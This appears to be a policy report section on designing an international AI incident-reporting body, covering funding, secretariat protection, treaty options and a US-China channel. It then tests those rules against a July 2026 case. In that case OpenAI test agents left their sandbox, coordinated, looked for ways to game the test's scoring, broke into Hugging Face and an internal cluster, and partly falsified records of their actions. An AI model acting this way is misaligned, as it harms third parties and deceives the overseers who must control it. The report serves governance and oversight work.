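Van der Stoel's letters usually became public months later, but they had no fixed release date. An AI body could send its alert to members at once, publish an anonymised summary after 90 days and release the factual report after a year. The exact periods matter less than the default, which should be to publish unless two-thirds of members vote for a delay.

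The delay can also harm people, who may go on using a faulty product for months while their government knows about the fault. Urgent safety advice should therefore go to the public immediately, without the report behind it. Governments and developers will reply that some details, such as a method for breaking into networks, remain dangerous after a year. The body could remove such details permanently, but it would have to disclose this and say whether its conclusions depended on them, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic. Readers would still have to trust the secretariat on those points.

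### Secure the secretariat in law

The founding text should name the unit that analyses reports, fix its minimum staff and give its head the power to send alerts without political approval. The head could serve a single term of perhaps seven years, so they would not need to seek reappointment.

The African Union's early-warning system lost its unit in a reorganisation even though the system had a legal basis in Article 12 of its protocol. The legal basis for an AI reporting body should therefore be specific about how its secretariat can be abolished or merged. A clause requiring a vote of members first would at least have forced a discussion in the African Union's case. Such a clause would also make a badly run secretariat hard to reform, so members would need a way to remove its head for misconduct and an outside review every few years.

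### Who should pay?

Every source of income gives someone leverage over the body. Donations are the quickest to arrange, but CEWARN's monitors lost their contracts when donor funding stalled. Assessed contributions spread the cost among members, though members may pay late, and at the OSCE a single state can block the budget. Company fees would grow with the industry. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from drug company fees, but those companies need its approval to sell their products across the EU. An AI reporting body would have no licence to offer, and its fees would come from a handful of companies that it was reporting on.

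The table uses invented figures to show what happens when the largest payer leaves. The body's yearly budget of $20 million covers a round-the-clock alert desk and secure systems ($8 million), analysts ($7 million), and help for poorer members building national reporting systems ($5 million).

| Invented example | One donor pays 70% | No payer may exceed 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | $14 million | $3 million |
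| Money left when that payer leaves | $6 million | $17 million |
| Alert desk ($8 million) | $2 million short | Fully funded |
| Analysts ($7 million) | No money | Fully funded |
| Help for poorer members ($5 million) | No money | $2 million |
| Extra that the others must pay to restore the budget | $14 million, or about 2.3 times what they already pay | $3 million, or about 18% of what they already pay |

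The cap works only if other members are willing to pay more. Suppose they will give only the $6 million they contribute in the first case. A strict 15% cap then limits the largest payer to about $1.1 million and the whole budget to about $7.1 million, which doesn't cover the alert desk. Founders could avoid this by letting a rich member give more than its capped share and putting the excess into a reserve that keeps the desk running if a member leaves.

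Assessed contributions should therefore pay for the alert desk and the analysts. If members cannot agree on a new budget, last year's should continue, adjusted for inflation. Governments could recover the cost from their AI companies through a levy, as ECOWAS members do with importers. Companies then could not withhold money from the body, although governments still could. Gifts could pay for training, which the body can interrupt without missing a warning.

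### A treaty or a voluntary network?

A treaty can oblige governments to report, protect the secretariat's staff and files, and satisfy the EU's condition that confidential material go abroad only under an arrangement that guarantees secrecy. But a treaty can take years, and in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Governments can move fast after a disaster, as they did when they adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl, but an AI body ought to exist before a comparable AI disaster happens.

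A voluntary network could start within months using the AI safety institutes and the OECD's reporting framework. The nuclear industry's system for sharing operating experience shows that such a network can last for decades, even with rival states as members. But a voluntary network has little power over a member that reports nothing.

A treaty doesn't prevent withdrawal, as the American departure from the World Health Organization showed. Its main advantage over a voluntary network is that a government that failed to report would be breaking a promise, which others could hold against it. It is probably best to start with a voluntary network, a short binding agreement on confidentiality so that European regulators can take part, and a set date for negotiating a duty to report. Governments may let that date pass. IGAD was still asking its members to ratify the statute of its security channel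 years after planning the channel. If the date does pass, the agreement should at least require each government to explain publicly why it hasn't begun negotiating.

### Like-minded states first, or China from the start?

A group of like-minded states would agree faster on secrecy and definitions. But it would lack its most important members, the United States and China, neither of which signed the September call for shared reporting. A body of signatories would mostly receive reports about models built in other countries.

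The US and China have meanwhile begun to make their own arrangement. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). By the end of that week the two countries had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes AI, and neither text defines an incident. By 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

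*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated one-page plan, proposes voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting, on the assumption that mistrust would rule out anything stricter. A government would have 48 hours to send a short summary of the failure, its effects and whether the developer had contained it, through an existing secure contact point. A working group of developers from both countries would review the reports. The plan addresses the danger, particular to rivals, that one might mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack.

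Its triggers are poorly chosen. They are death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure lasting over an hour. The $25.6 million fraud that Wei and Heim cite as an example of AI-assisted crime is 128 times the financial threshold, although it threatened neither state. A theft of model weights that had not yet caused any loss would not qualify. The third question in Gomez and colleagues' framework would be a better starting point. Review by developers would also show each company its competitors' failures, so officials or technical institutes should do the reviewing.

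Godek and Elmgren would build a standing dialogue around the channel, in which officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on a series of military talks on safety at sea. China suspended those talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The contact point for urgent warnings should therefore stay open even if the meetings stop. States also need agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up. Without them, leaders' support yields "a channel rather than a process", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

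Some signs suggest that China would consider something wider. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Xi Jinping calling for "early warning and emergency response systems" and a "consensus-based" global framework. MIRI campaigns for strict international limits on AI and collected these statements to show that China is willing, so they are weak evidence of what its negotiators would accept. A consensus rule could also let a single state block the body's work, as when one state's objection closed the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine.

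Founders can combine the two approaches. Willing states could start the network under rules open to any government on equal terms, while the United States and China run their channel for urgent warnings. Both systems could use the same form and short list of triggers, which would make them easier to merge later. The two powers should also promise to tell any third country about warnings that affect it. Otherwise, American and Chinese officials might both know of a fault in software that Brazilian hospitals use and not tell Brazil.

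### Could a body that states accept still do its job?

Most of the features that win states' consent also limit what the body can do. Confidentiality hides failures, non-punitive reporting leaves others to deal with wrongdoing, and a narrow scope excludes many victims. If the founders also let governments decide whether to report, what the analysts may write and when an alert goes out, states will be able to accept the body only because it can't cause them any difficulty. The African Union's vulnerability assessments, which governments controlled and mostly ignored, came close to this.

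Van der Stoel was useful as High Commissioner on National Minorities even though he could not punish anyone and worked mostly in private. He could visit a country without permission and put his findings before other governments. The founders of an AI body could similarly give up penalties, early publicity and technical detail. In return, they should insist on the power to ask a government about an event it has not reported and to warn members without that government's consent, with a fixed deadline for both. In his best cases, Van der Stoel also had the EU's influence behind him. An AI body might have nothing comparable unless large markets made access depend on cooperation.

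Washington and Beijing may refuse these powers. Some diplomats would then accept a universal body without them and hope to strengthen it later. CEWARN's record gives that hope limited support. Its members let it examine more subjects, but they added no legal duties and kept control over who reported. A weak universal body could also do harm by letting governments claim that the problem was under control. If the founders cannot have both universal membership and the three powers, a smaller body with the powers is the better choice. It could still question the two governments about incidents that victims and researchers had reported, and publish any failure to answer.

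## How would these rules have worked in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026?

After Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems, nobody knew for four days whose agents they were. The proposed body could have shortened that delay. It could also have asked OpenAI about earlier warning signs, which the company did not describe in full until late August. But the case exposes gaps in the proposed rules, starting with the list of reportable events.

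### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had turned off some safeguards and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks left messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat.

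They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that they ran code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The best outside evidence comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had first described the aim as stealing the test's answers.

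OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the test but decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal system. They shut that system down, and testing resumed two days later.

OpenAI blames the attack on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable". The missed signs support California, although they are easier to read in hindsight. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, while OpenAI credits its own alert on 19 July.

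METR's team could not settle either dispute. OpenAI limited their inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own response. The team spent six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

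### Who was told, and under which law?

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear which authorities these were or when they heard about the intrusion. OpenAI's account of its initial response names the companies it contacted but no authorities.

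California's law did not require a report. An official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack caused too little harm to qualify, except arguably under the law's clause on models that deceive their developers.

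When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's team later found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. This finding strengthens the argument that deception occurred, but it is much weaker evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the clause also requires. Arnold and Llerena thought that condition was the hardest to meet.

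European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo (2026). The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally, so this looks like an informal briefing. Bastians and Herbosch considered the attack reportable under Article 55. But The Next Web notes that the duty begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was on sale in a version with more safeguards.

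There is no clear evidence that any national government outside the United States received a formal notice. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of regulators around the world on disclosing such behaviour, but this does not show who heard about the attack in July.

A coalition of 15 American states later asked OpenAI for information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up related profits. The court has not ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, as Boone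 (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

### The case under the proposed rules

Suppose the body had existed in July 2026 with the United States as a member, and that OpenAI had told Washington as soon as it understood what had happened. The middle column of the table contains facts, and the right-hand column is supposition.

| Date | Fact | Supposition |
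|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. It does not know which model the attacker used. | The secretariat reads the announcement and asks Washington to verify it within 24 hours. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. | Washington confirms the intrusion but not its source. The secretariat alerts members and asks them to have their developers check their own agents. |
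| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. An alert leads staff to start stopping the tests. | If a developer has already recognised its agents, it stops them before this happens. |
| 20 July (hour 0) | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and connect their investigations. | OpenAI tells Washington. The event now qualifies as a loss of control. |
| 21 July (hour 24) | OpenAI publicly admits its role. | Washington's deadline. It names the developer and the software that needs repair, and keeps the methods secret. |
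| 22 July (hour 48) | OpenAI is still investigating. | The secretariat's deadline to warn every member. Washington may comment but cannot stop the warning. |
| 23 to 31 July | OpenAI reports the models involved shut down, then finds another version running on 29 July. Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies during tests. | The secretariat keeps the alert open and treats the two companies' incidents as related. |
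| 26 August | OpenAI and METR's team publish their reports. | The secretariat finishes its own analysis. Washington has two days to reply, and the reply goes out with it. |
| 20 October | California's investigation is under way. | The secretariat publishes an anonymised summary, 90 days after the warning. |
| July 2027 | Still in the future. | The secretariat publishes its factual report, unless two-thirds of members vote for a delay. |

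The rules would have helped most between 16 and 20 July. When the companies compared their findings, Hugging Face reported that the address of an internal OpenAI system had appeared in its investigation. If the secretariat had circulated the address to developers on 17 July, OpenAI might have recognised it before the events of 19 July. But it is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the address, and the company might have hesitated to share evidence from a criminal case.

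After 20 July the body would have done little to speed up disclosure, because OpenAI went public within a day. But it could have added detail by asking whether there had been earlier signs. Other governments might then have learned about the events of May and June several weeks before the public did.

### Where the rules fell short

The first list of reportable events covers an attack by AI agents on another country's networks, but OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. The case would have qualified only as a loss of control, which nobody could establish until 20 July. The list should cover an attack by AI agents on any outside organisation, although this would bring more reports about purely domestic cases.

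Gomez and colleagues' escalation questions lead to a reasonable answer if the body applies them carefully. On 20 July OpenAI could not yet confirm that it had shut everything down, which calls for immediate escalation. An assessor who trusted its 23 July statement would have closed the alert six days too early. Even with that mistake, the final question would have justified an alert, because the cause could affect other developers. The question about legal exclusions is the dangerous one, because a body that adopted Europe's market test as an exclusion could discard the case on the ground that the main model was unreleased.

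The 24-hour deadline would not have helped with the earlier signs. The 24 hours start when an official learns of an event, and there is no evidence that any official knew about the 5 July takeover at the time. For the deadline to apply to such near misses, a national law would have to require companies to report them.

Federalism creates another gap. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Under the proposed rule, the United States would have to report any qualifying case that a Californian official knew about, but the federal government could do so only if California passed it on.

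The lawsuit also tests the rule that separates facts from blame. Bonta cites OpenAI's publications and its admission about the 80 cases, so lawyers at other companies may now advise them to say less. But the state's inquiry produced a much higher count than voluntary disclosure had, and California still accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details. Barring the use of the body's reports as evidence, while still letting Bonta issue subpoenas, would preserve both voluntary disclosure and state inquiries as sources of information.

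The publication timetable would have been harmless but mostly redundant, since everyone knew about the case and an anonymised summary in October could hardly have disguised it. The attack doesn't show whether the rules on funding or on protecting the secretariat would work. The pressure METR's investigators described is a reason to give the body's analysts secure posts and a right of access that does not depend on an invitation.

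### If Washington refused to share

Suppose OpenAI told the US government in confidence on 20 July, and Washington classified the matter and told OpenAI to say nothing. Hugging Face's announcement would already be public, so the rule on open sources would still apply. The secretariat would ask Washington its question, record the refusal and warn members that AI agents of unknown origin had attacked a platform with users around the world.

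Other governments could also report. If OpenAI had already briefed the Commission, European officials could send the body what they knew, provided a confidentiality agreement was in place. Hugging Face could supply the internal address it had found. The secretariat might therefore identify OpenAI without American help, and the US government would have a right of reply but no veto.

The rules would fail wherever only OpenAI had the information. The secretariat could not find out how many agents had taken part, whether they were still running or what had happened in May. It would get no reliable answer to the question about shutting down the system, so it would have to treat a refusal to answer as a reason to escalate. The US government would resent this and might stop reporting other cases.

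Refusal would do the most damage where no outsider had noticed anything. More than 50 of the incidents OpenAI counted were not public when California sued, and the body would probably never have heard of most of them. California writes that OpenAI agents in other incidents reached foreign government databases containing health information. Governments whose own systems are at risk have a strong reason to insist on the duty to report, but if Washington ignored that duty, they would have to detect the intrusion themselves.

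### If the developer were in China

Suppose the agents belonged to a Chinese company and the victim was still American. Because the attack crossed a border, the case would qualify under the original list as soon as investigators traced it to China. The United States could report it without waiting for China. The secretariat would ask China for an explanation, attach any reply, and warn members even if China did not respond.

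Beijing would have to decide whether to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model. China's cybersecurity rules might require the company to report quickly to Chinese authorities, since the agents also damaged the company's systems, but the report would stay in China unless Beijing chose to share it.

Blame would be much harder to keep out of the body's work if the intrusion had come from abroad. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, told KQED that the same intrusion, carried out deliberately by a foreign state, would probably be seen as dangerous cyber-espionage and eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. In the first days, American officials would struggle to tell an accident from a deliberate operation. They might also withhold their best evidence to protect intelligence sources, in which case both governments would be keeping information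 from the body.

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would be more useful than the secretariat in those first hours. China could use it to say privately that the attack was an accident and that the company was shutting the agents down. The two governments did not agree to create such a channel until September. Even with one, the United States could not independently check the message, so the rule on escalation would again depend on what the developer said.

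Knowing which model the attacker used might not settle who was responsible. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it could not rule out that the attacker had used a model anyone can download. Hugging Face had used one itself, the Chinese GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack, because the safety filters on commercial models had blocked its requests. If an unknown attacker ran a downloaded Chinese model, the Chinese developer could truthfully say that it was unable to control or stop the agents. Read literally, the shutdown question would then require immediate escalation of every incident involving a downloadable model. For those models, the body would have to put the question to whoever was running the agents and, until it found them, base its decision to escalate on the severity and spread of the harm.
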